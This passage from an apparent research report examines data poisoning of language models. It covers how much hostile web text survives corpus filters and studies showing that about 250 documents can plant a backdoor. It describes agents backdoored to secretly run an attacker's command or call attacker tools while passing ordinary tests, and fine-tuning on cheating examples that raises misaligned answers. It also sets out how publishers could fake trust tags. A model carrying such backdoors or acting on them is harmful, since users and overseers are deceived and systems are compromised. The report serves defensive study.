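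Of the 14 Poison Fountain documents, ten were code and four were text. When Zhang and colleagues ran a larger sample of the service's text through reproductions of public pipelines, 13.0% survived FineWeb's and 50.8% survived C4's. At those rates, about two of the four archived text documents would get into a corpus like C4, and perhaps none into one like FineWeb.

Poisoned code could get much further if someone uploaded it to public repositories. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Yet when the researchers read a sample of the poisoned files, two thirds contained errors such as broken logic. StarCoder2's builders also select code partly by its licence, so an uploader would have a reason to add a permissive one, which takes a single file.

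The clearest case of such text in a finished corpus comes from Nepenthes. FineWeb was built from crawls up to June 2025, which were too early to include Poison Fountain text but did include 53 Nepenthes pages. Two of those crawls contained 36 of the pages. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from these two crawls and found one of the 36. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. One in 36 (2.8%) is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept in the researchers' test.

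### Counting Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes on a far larger scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose builders filtered out the network's domains, cites 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. DFRLab compared Common Crawl's records for the network's English-language site with the site's own list of pages, and found about 40,000 pages from that site in Common Crawl by November 2025. The site's robots.txt and page list make it easy to crawl, which partly explains the growth in the number of pages collected. DFRLab also suspects that Common Crawl's software began ranking the domain as more valuable.

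The count leaves out the network's sites in other languages, so it understates how much of the network's content Common Crawl holds. It also doesn't show how many of the crawled pages a corpus builder would keep. DFRLab tried to find out what models had learned by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued the article word for word. But that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages.

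Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. Common Crawl had saved a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times, and the model recited almost all of it. The model could not recite articles from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab concludes that text in Common Crawl doesn't always end up in the training data. That is probably right, but the failed recitation is weak evidence for it, because a model can train on text without being able to recite it. The RT result also doesn't prove that the text came through Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied the article.

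Counting web addresses can also overstate how much text a crawler has saved. Common Crawl holds many pages from Glassbridge, a group of sites that spread Chinese state media. DFRLab opened several of the archived pages and found no article text, because the articles load through scripts. Paid press releases on the same sites didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one almost word for word.

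In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and found a much higher count, 1.97 million matching pages in 2024. This figure probably includes many ordinary newspapers, because *Pravda* ("truth") is a common newspaper name and two thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which well-known papers use it. The matches also go back to 2013, a decade before the network's own dataset begins. Brandizzi judged only about 2.68% of the documents to be hardcore propaganda. If that share held in 2024, the count, which excludes English pages, would fall to about 53,000.

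Brandizzi also found pages from the same domains in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They were more common in the part rated high quality (30 per million documents) than in the part rated low quality (2 per million). Brandizzi takes this as a sign that filters handle subtle propaganda poorly. But the quality filter may have been working as intended if many of the pages came from real newspapers. Someone would have to read the pages to tell which explanation is right.

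### Text that a chatbot looks up

Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots involve web search rather than a training corpus. AI assistants often search the web while answering a question, and can repeat false claims from a page as soon as a search finds it. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Pretraining takes months, so despite the title, the ranking could not have reached the chatbots that way.

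In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to a Reddit group that invents stories to mislead AI models and partly to the AI wrongly combining its sources.

A page that a chatbot takes in doesn't automatically become training data, because a developer still has to collect it for training and keep it after filtering. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns instead that whatever a chatbot takes in becomes part of its training data. The column describes a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, that published a hundred reports in nine days to influence chatbots.

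The difference matters most when someone discovers the false text. An operator can stop an assistant from retrieving a site by blocking its domain. DFRLab says the only remedy for a model that has already trained on the text is to retrain it from scratch.

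## How few hostile documents are enough to change a model?

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In experiments with models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. More complicated behaviour has taken far more hostile text, and damage to a model's general quality depends mainly on the share of bad text in the corpus. A filter can therefore be accurate enough to protect general quality and still let in enough documents for a backdoor.

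### Measuring poison as a percentage

Researchers first described pretraining attacks by the share of the corpus that the attacker controlled. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, from October 2024, set this share at 0.1%. The team trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then put the models through clean post-training, which includes instruction tuning, and checked which of four attacks still worked:

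| What the attacker wanted the model to do | Trigger needed | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat private text from its instructions | Yes | Persisted, and larger models were more vulnerable |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favour one product, or one false fact, over another | No | Persisted |

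The third attack did change the models, which often produced nonsense when given the trigger. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, so the failure is weak evidence about stronger models.

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. The team argued that an attacker could supply that much through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be nearly 0.3% of the corpus. To reach 0.1%, the attacker would have to replace more than a third of that vulnerable text, and somebody would probably notice editing on that scale.

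The team also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. It clearly worked when that data made up 0.001% of the corpus (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Every model had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attack depended on the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of hostile documents from the effect of their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 hostile documents, regardless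 of the model's size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 hostile documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

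Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's strength had depended on that percentage, the attack should have been much weaker on the largest model.

The timing supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, which took part in the research, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after training on roughly 100 to 125 hostile documents, even though the larger model had trained on almost twice as much clean text by then.

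Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of hostile examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model obey harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

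*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that can use software tools. The backdoor made an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge, and the researchers counted it as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No attempt with fewer than 750 hostile examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half of the fine-tuning data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and is not always 250.

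### Why clean text offers so little protection

Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data. Triggers are also usually rare in ordinary text, so few clean examples contradict the backdoor.

This second explanation wouldn't apply to an attacker who wants a model to prefer one carmaker to another, because a large corpus contains plenty of honest text about both companies, and adding more could weaken the effect. None of these experiments tested whether a planted preference depends on the number of hostile documents or on their share, so the 250-document result may not apply to propaganda and advertising.

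Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much the same as before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only 20% of the data was hostile, the rate rose to 16%.

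They suggest that the clean examples teach the model what the trigger is. If every example contains both the task and the special instruction, the model can associate the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples show the same kind of task done properly without the instruction, so only the instruction still predicts the bad behaviour. The hostile examples would have seemed nearly harmless if tested on their own. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so they don't show how often this happens in a web corpus.

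Clean data also makes a backdoor harder to notice. In the *SilentCall* experiments, 36 models with a working backdoor had trained on at least as many clean examples as hostile ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

### Limits of the 250-document result

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour that researchers can measure without post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the hostile examples. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

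Another open question is what counts as a document. The hostile documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues used in their filtering tests had about 40 words. If the total number of tokens matters, it would take about 8,000 such comments to match 250 documents. A comment on a page that accepts them has about a 4% chance of being included, so an attacker would have to post about 200,000 comments, compared with 6,300 if each comment counted as a full document.

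Anthropic argues that the exact number of hostile documents matters less to attackers than getting any text into the corpus, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. That may be right, but the experiments did not test whether one long page works as well as 250 separate ones. In the German-switching experiment, putting many hostile examples in the same training step made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model has to be trained on the behaviour in a certain number of separate steps.

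### Backdoors that make an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which a command-line agent (one that operates a computer by typing commands) downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The hostile text appeared only in pretraining. The team then turned each pretrained model into an agent through three clean stages: training on example tasks, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

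They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with a hostile share of 0.1%. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a common kind of text that could appear in a victim's own requests. The table gives the average of three runs after all post-training:

| Model size | Common trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Common trigger, each try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, each try |
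|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The best-known figure from this work, about 92%, is the share of prompts for which the agent runs the command at least once in 32 tries. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but the risk in a single encounter is closer to 51%. Results also varied widely between runs, ranging from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the common trigger.

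All three models were trained on the same amount of hostile text, and the larger ones were more vulnerable to it. It is unknown whether this pattern continues at the size of commercial models, but nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the common trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts before post-training and 92.0% after the first stage. The first figure was probably lower because the raw model hadn't yet learned to respond as an agent. The next two stages changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

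Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. On similar tasks without the trigger, the post-trained agents ran the hostile command in at most 0.06% of tries, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests.

### Similar amounts of text, very different results

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. At 0.0005% of the corpus, the hostile text came to 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document result. It was spread over 2,500 shorter documents. The table puts these doses beside those from the gibberish experiments:

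| Experiment | Behaviour | Hostile tokens | Share of training text | Tested after post-training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Gibberish | 100,000 | 0.0001% | Yes | No clear effect |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | Gibberish | 168,000 | 0.00006% to 0.0014% | No | Failed at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Gibberish | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | No | Worked at every size |
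| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents | Running a command | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Yes | Worked on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries each |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Yes | Clear effect |

The two teams' results for gibberish are fairly consistent. The attack failed at 168,000 tokens or fewer and worked at 420,000 or more, although the share of the corpus varied widely. A similar amount of text had only a slight effect on whether the agent ran a command. The 1.4% comes from a single run with the rare trigger, and the agent ran the command on 0.07% of individual tries. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real.

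Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the attack never worked. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, totaling only about 50,000 tokens.

These experiments don't establish how many documents an attacker would need to plant a command backdoor reliably. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, one 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the command on 20.8% of prompts, but a 4-billion-parameter model did so on only 0.8%. The smaller model had trained on less text, so the documents made up a larger share of its corpus. That may not explain the difference, because other models of its size averaged only 4.0% with about ten times as much hostile text and a higher share. With so few runs, chance could explain much of it.

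A low attack success rate after post-training doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because later training can strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a backdoor that makes models call an attacker-controlled tool. After fine-tuning, the models called it on at most 0.2% of inputs. Clean reinforcement learning then raised this rate to 40–98% on the kind of inputs used in training and 13–30% on new ones.

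The increase occurs because the attacker can make the tool return correct answers, so a model that calls it earns more reward than one that works alone, and training reinforces the call. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, running the hostile command didn't help the agent finish its task, which may be why reinforcement learning had little effect. Zhang planted the habit in fine-tuning, so we don't yet know whether a slight tendency learned from a few web pages could grow in the same way.

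### General damage depends on the share

Bad text can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this by training models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or with conversations that switched language. They compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way and measured how much higher its perplexity was on clean text. If ε is the hostile share of the training text and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, the results roughly follow a power law:

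Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as a filter removes more bad text. Halving the bad share halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

A simple model of training predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and its error on clean text is lowest at θ₀. Near that point the error curve looks like the bottom of a bowl, and the extra error is

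½h(θ − θ₀)²

where h measures how steep the bowl is. The bad text pulls θ away with a force of about εg, where g is how strongly it disagrees with the clean text. The bowl pulls back with a force of h(θ − θ₀), so θ settles about εg/h away from its best value. Putting this distance into the formula gives an extra error of

ε²g² / (2h)

The damage is proportional to ε² because the error curve is flat at its minimum, so a small shift away from it adds very little error. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, as long as the error changes smoothly and the clean text has a single well-defined best setting nearby.

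The exponents the researchers measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Something in real training must therefore break the simple model's assumptions. They propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information.

A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but one that doesn't gives bad text more influence. Let τ be the level at which the learner cuts off extreme examples. Raising τ reduces the error from lost information in proportion to τ^(−β), but increases the error from bad text in proportion to ετ^γ, where β and γ depend on the data. The two are in balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Both errors are then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since the damage grows with the square of the error, the exponent is

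a = 2β / (β + γ)

This is below 2 and usually not a whole number. It approaches 2 only when β is very large, which means that extreme examples carry almost no useful information.

The exponent can also depend on how much data there is for each feature the model has to learn. In one version of the theory, it is 1 if every feature appears in many examples, but 0.5 if each appears in only a few, because a single bad example can then outweigh the good ones. Cutting the share of bad examples to a hundredth of its original level would reduce the damage to a hundredth in the first case and a tenth in the second, compared with a ten-thousandth under the simple model.

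Halder and colleagues prove these results for a simplified learner. To apply them to language models, they hypothesize that the length of training acts as the cut-off. They also used larger hostile shares than backdoor studies do, and warn that the power law may not extend to very small shares. The finding that general damage rises with the hostile share doesn't depend on their explanation for it.

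### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 hostile documents that all teach the same simple backdoor, along with a much larger amount of ordinary bad text. The table shows what remains after filters of different quality, assuming that general damage is proportional to the share of bad text:

| Share of bad documents that the filter removes | Hostile documents left | General damage left |
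|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 97.5% | 250 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1% |

A filter that removes 90% of bad text prevents most of the general damage. But if an attacker placed 10,000 hostile documents, it would leave 1,000, four times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave only 100, which was too few to install the backdoor in any run. If the attacker had placed a million documents, it would have to remove 99.99%. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them.

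For general damage, a builder can reasonably judge a filter by its average error, which the theory of learning from noisy labels bounds. If a few percent of licence or quality labels are wrong by accident, the model may get slightly worse. How much worse depends on what the mislabelled pages contain. Machine-written reviews, for example, may do less harm than the gibberish in Halder and colleagues' experiments.

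A filter that relies on publishers' labels adds to the risk of backdoors because its mistakes aren't independent. If all 10,000 hostile documents are on one site with a false open licence, a filter that selects documents by licence may accept every one of them, even if 99.9% of the licence labels in the whole crawl are correct.

False exclusion labels matter more for general quality than for simple backdoors. They remove honest text but add no hostile documents, so an attacker who needed 250 documents still needs about 250. But the share of bad text rises. If 1% of a corpus is bad and false exclusion labels remove a fifth of the good text, the bad share becomes about 1.25%. If general damage is proportional to that share, it would grow by about a quarter, in addition to any harm from having less training text.

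## What happens when the model reads the label instead of a filter?

When a developer puts a label in front of a document's text as a tag, a false label may change how much the model learns from the document, but not whether the document is in the corpus. Tags that record where a page came from can make pretraining more efficient. Small fine-tuning experiments also suggest that models absorb statements more readily when the tag on them has previously marked reliable text. No published study seems to have tested pretraining with tags that publishers fake.

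### How tagging works

Researchers call this method metadata conditioning. In a simple version, a page from Wikipedia would begin like this during training:

```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

The Danube is the second-longest river in Europe.
```

The model learns to predict each word of the page from everything before it, including the tag. Suppose the tag names the site, and one site gives accurate dates while another mostly prints jokes. The tag then helps to predict the next word, so training pushes the model to learn the difference between the sites, even though nobody has rated them. However, tagging a page doesn't satisfy an opt-out, because the model still trains on the page.

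### Source tags and training efficiency

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put domain names before pages for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%. The final phase matters because people normally use a model without supplying domain names. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 across ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for training that included the final phase.

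The tagged model reached that score after 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion the untagged model needed. The gain in score is only one point, from a single run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The team also found improvements at other sizes up to 8 billion parameters and on two other corpora.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the model's average score was still 56.7, which suggests that the tags mainly show which documents belong together. The model may learn from this grouping which sources are useful, or it may just organise the material better without learning anything about their usefulness. The saving therefore doesn't establish that the model treats some sources as more reliable than others.

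*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) compared three kinds of tag (full web addresses, quality scores and topic labels) by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not reduce the number of tokens needed. The advantage of web addresses appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. The team also tried Gao and colleagues' two-phase method and found no gain, possibly because the data, models and test software differed from Gao's.

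A follow-up in November partly reversed the finding about scores and topics. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that these tags do help if they are detailed enough:

| Tag | Average score on nine tests | Tokens needed to match 100 billion untagged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality score, whole numbers | 46.6 | No saving |
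| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 | No saving |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3 | 80 billion |

Giving the model both the full address and the detailed score sped up early training, but the model ended up no better than one without tags, and the reason is unclear.

### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested trust more directly, in work that first circulated in 2023. Their tags were random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from the training data:

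1. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. They wrote definitions linking each alias to a person, and began each definition with one of two tags.
3. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these definitions, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers. If one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the second tag never fitted.
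4. They fine-tuned the model again on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions.
5. They asked the model about the new aliases. All the new definitions were true, so any difference had to come from the tags.

The model did better on aliases that had appeared with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant" and found it across 20 repeats. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank when each training step used more examples, which is one reason to doubt that it would carry over fully to pretraining.

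In a related experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news outlets, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched one outlet's version. They then asked the model about the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions had always matched the same outlet, the model repeated that outlet's description 98% of the time. When they had matched it 75% of the time, the model still did so 92% of the time. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early tests of whether it would also act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

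One result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues complicates the idea that the model learns to trust the reliable tag. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on everything in one stage. If the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, a publisher could gain as much from a new domain as from a trusted one.

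Attempts to find similar effects from ordinary signs of credibility have been less successful. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that present false facts as true. It compared versions of the documents that cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and the models absorbed the false facts about equally well each time. The names appeared in the text rather than in a tag, and the models hadn't first been trained to connect particular names with accuracy, so this isn't a direct replication. The result still suggests that citing a well-known institution adds little when thousands of documents repeat the same claim.

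### When a trusted tag is wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were only partly reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the good tag more than true definitions under the bad one. This happened even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. A model can therefore absorb a few false statements because they share a tag with many true ones.

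In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, the closest test of a faked tag, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct answer. When they moved the note to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97% to 100% of the time. Similar models trained without the notes did so about 12% to 16% of the time. When the test had no notes, the models trained with them still got 72% to 78% of the questions right, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed how much they depended on the notes.

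A model trained on "Reward" notes also followed an unfamiliar label, "(Quality: High)", to a wrong answer 80% of the time. Telling it to ignore the notes barely helped. The notes' reliability in training mattered much more. On a set of science questions, the model followed a misleading note 94.6% of the time after training on notes that were always right, and 5.3% of the time after training on notes that were right half the time.

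This is a harsher test than a web corpus would be, because the note revealed the answer the model had to find, whereas a domain name is only weak evidence of a page's accuracy. Jia and Wu also changed the notes after training, but a dishonest publisher would supply false tags during training. Nobody seems to have pretrained a model on tagged web pages while simulated publishers faked the tags to promote a claim.

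A developer may not be able to solve the problem by stating outright that a source is unreliable, at least when the statement is in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said that the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

### Which tags are hard to fake?

| Tag | What a publisher must do to fake it |
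|---|---|
| Domain name, recorded by the crawler | Buy the domain, break into it or get text onto one of its pages |
| Rest of the web address | Rename the page |
| Self-declared quality mark | Edit one line |
| Quality score, computed by the developer | Write text that the scoring model rates highly |

Domain names are the hardest of these to fake, but they don't identify who wrote a particular passage. A hostile comment on a cycling club's page would carry the club's domain name, just as it benefits from the club's licence.

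The rest of the address helps the model, but publishers can easily manipulate it. In the November study by Fan and colleagues, the domain alone raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.2, and the full address raised it to 47.7. Part of the benefit therefore depends on words the publisher chooses. For example, a propagandist could file an article under `/peer-reviewed/`.

Publishers can't edit a score that the developer assigns, but they can write text to score well. Much of Poison Fountain's flawed text scored well with the DCLM classifier, for example. If developers used that score as a tag, such text would enter training marked as good.

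A publisher could also choose a domain name that sounds trustworthy. Gao and colleagues found that the wording of an address affects a tagged model's answers. The model scored 60.9% on common-sense questions when they followed a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Made-up addresses that sounded like quiz sites also helped. A model might therefore treat a new site with "encyclopedia" in its name somewhat like a real encyclopedia. Replacing domain names with random strings would prevent this, apparently without lowering average performance, but users could no longer steer the model with a well-chosen address.

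A publisher's simplest trick is to type a trusted tag into the page itself. Gao and colleagues' tags are plain text, so a propaganda site could begin every article with `URL: en.wikipedia.org`. For the first 90% of training, the developer would still put the site's real address before that line, and nobody has tested which the model would follow. In the last 10%, the developer adds no tags, so the copied line would be the only one and would look genuine. In the May study, Fan and colleagues enclosed their tags between two reserved markers. A publisher can't imitate these markers if the developer's software treats any typed copy of them as ordinary text.

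### What a trusted tag is worth

Suppose it takes 10,000 pages from an unknown site, at 50 cents a page, for a model to learn a claim. If a trusted tag makes each page count twice as much, the publisher needs only 5,000 pages and saves $2,500, so buying a trusted domain for $2,000 is worthwhile. If the tag makes each page count only 10% more, the publisher saves about $455, which is less than the price of the domain. Copying a self-declared mark costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile in both cases. Nobody has measured how much more a tagged page counts in pretraining, but the small effect in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment suggests the increase may be closer to 10% than to double.

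If a corpus includes older crawls, someone who buys a domain also gets its track record, because the previous owner's honest pages carry the same tag as the new owner's false ones. Suppose the old pages make 1,000 statements that the model can compare with other text, and 990 of them agree with it. The new owner can add about 42 false statements before the domain's reliability falls to 95%, and 320 before it falls to 75%. At both levels, models in the fine-tuning experiments still favoured the more reliable source.

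A self-declared mark also has a track record, but all the sites that use the mark share one record. The first publishers to fake the mark gain the most, because honest users keep it reliable. As more publishers fake it, the mark predicts less and the model has less reason to rely on it. This gives tagging an advantage over a filter, which keeps accepting every marked page however many of the marks are false.

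This correction works only for claims that other pages contradict. The model has no independent way to check facts, so training can teach it only whether a source agrees with the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source seem reliable. A network like Pravda could deliberately create such agreement by publishing the same claims on dozens of its sites, especially on subjects that few other people write about.

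## What can a corpus builder do without trusting the label?

A corpus builder can check a label against other records, ask for a signature, change how the pipeline collects text, or limit how much any one source can influence the result. Most of these measures catch careless errors well, but they catch lies only when they rely on something the publisher doesn't control. Training many models and taking a vote of their outputs gives the firmest guarantee, but while this suits a small filter, it is impractical for a large language model.

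### Checking one licence record against another

Cross-checking works best for scientific papers, because several databases record each paper's licence. *Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) built a chemistry corpus by looking papers up in Crossref, OpenAlex and Unpaywall. The team accepted a licence only if at least two databases agreed and the third did not contradict them. Of 963,697 papers, 582,683 (about 60%) passed. The team dropped some of the rest because their terms were too restrictive, not because their licences were in doubt.

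This rule catches an error that appears in only one database. Suppose two databases each have the wrong licence for 5% of papers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only 0.25%. If the second database copied all its records from the first, both are wrong for 5%, and the comparison catches no errors. If it copied half of them, both are wrong for about 2.6%.

The three databases are not fully independent. Crossref holds the licence terms publishers report, and Unpaywall collects licences from publishers and repositories, so a publisher's false statement can appear in both. For 24.6% of the accepted papers, the only evidence for the licence comes from those two databases. Amiri and colleagues found no licence conflicts in the finished corpus, but their rule had already removed every paper with a conflict, so this result is not evidence that the licences are accurate.

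Ordinary web pages have no comparable databases, so a builder has to weigh the marks on the page itself. C5, the collection of Creative Commons pages that *GPT-NL Public Corpus* describes, ranks a licence in the page's header data above a link in the body. The builders of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, wanted no wrongly accepted pages at all, so they filtered C5 further:

1. They grouped pages by domain and removed those without a suitable licence.
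2. They kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually covers the whole site.
3. They checked the domains with more than 250,000 words by hand and kept only those that passed.

About 37 million words remained from a Dutch collection of 2.76 billion tokens. Doubtful labels explain only part of the loss, because the team also rejected share-alike licences, including Wikipedia's, and C5 contains many duplicates.

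Ranking by position catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest publisher can put the tag in the position the filter ranks highest. Of the three steps, only the manual check could expose licence laundering, and only if the reviewer suspected that the text came from somewhere else.

### What a signature proves

Content credentials are signed statements about a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard for them. In outline, they work as follows:

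1. A certificate vendor issues a certificate that links the signer to a public key. The signer keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The signer's camera or software writes a statement, such as when it took a picture, and adds a hash of the picture.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with the private key.
4. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the picture still matches the hash.

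The check fails if someone alters the picture or the statement, and nobody can sign in another person's name without that person's private key. But the check shows only which key signed the file and whether the file has changed since. A signer can still sign a false statement, and a flaw in a camera can make it sign a picture it didn't take.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon added credentials to its Z6III camera through a service that it said "increases the credibility of images" (Nikon, 2025). According to Nikon's online manual, the camera records details such as the device, the time and the photographer in a form that is hard to tamper with. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign material from an uncertified camera. He later used the same flaw to get a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

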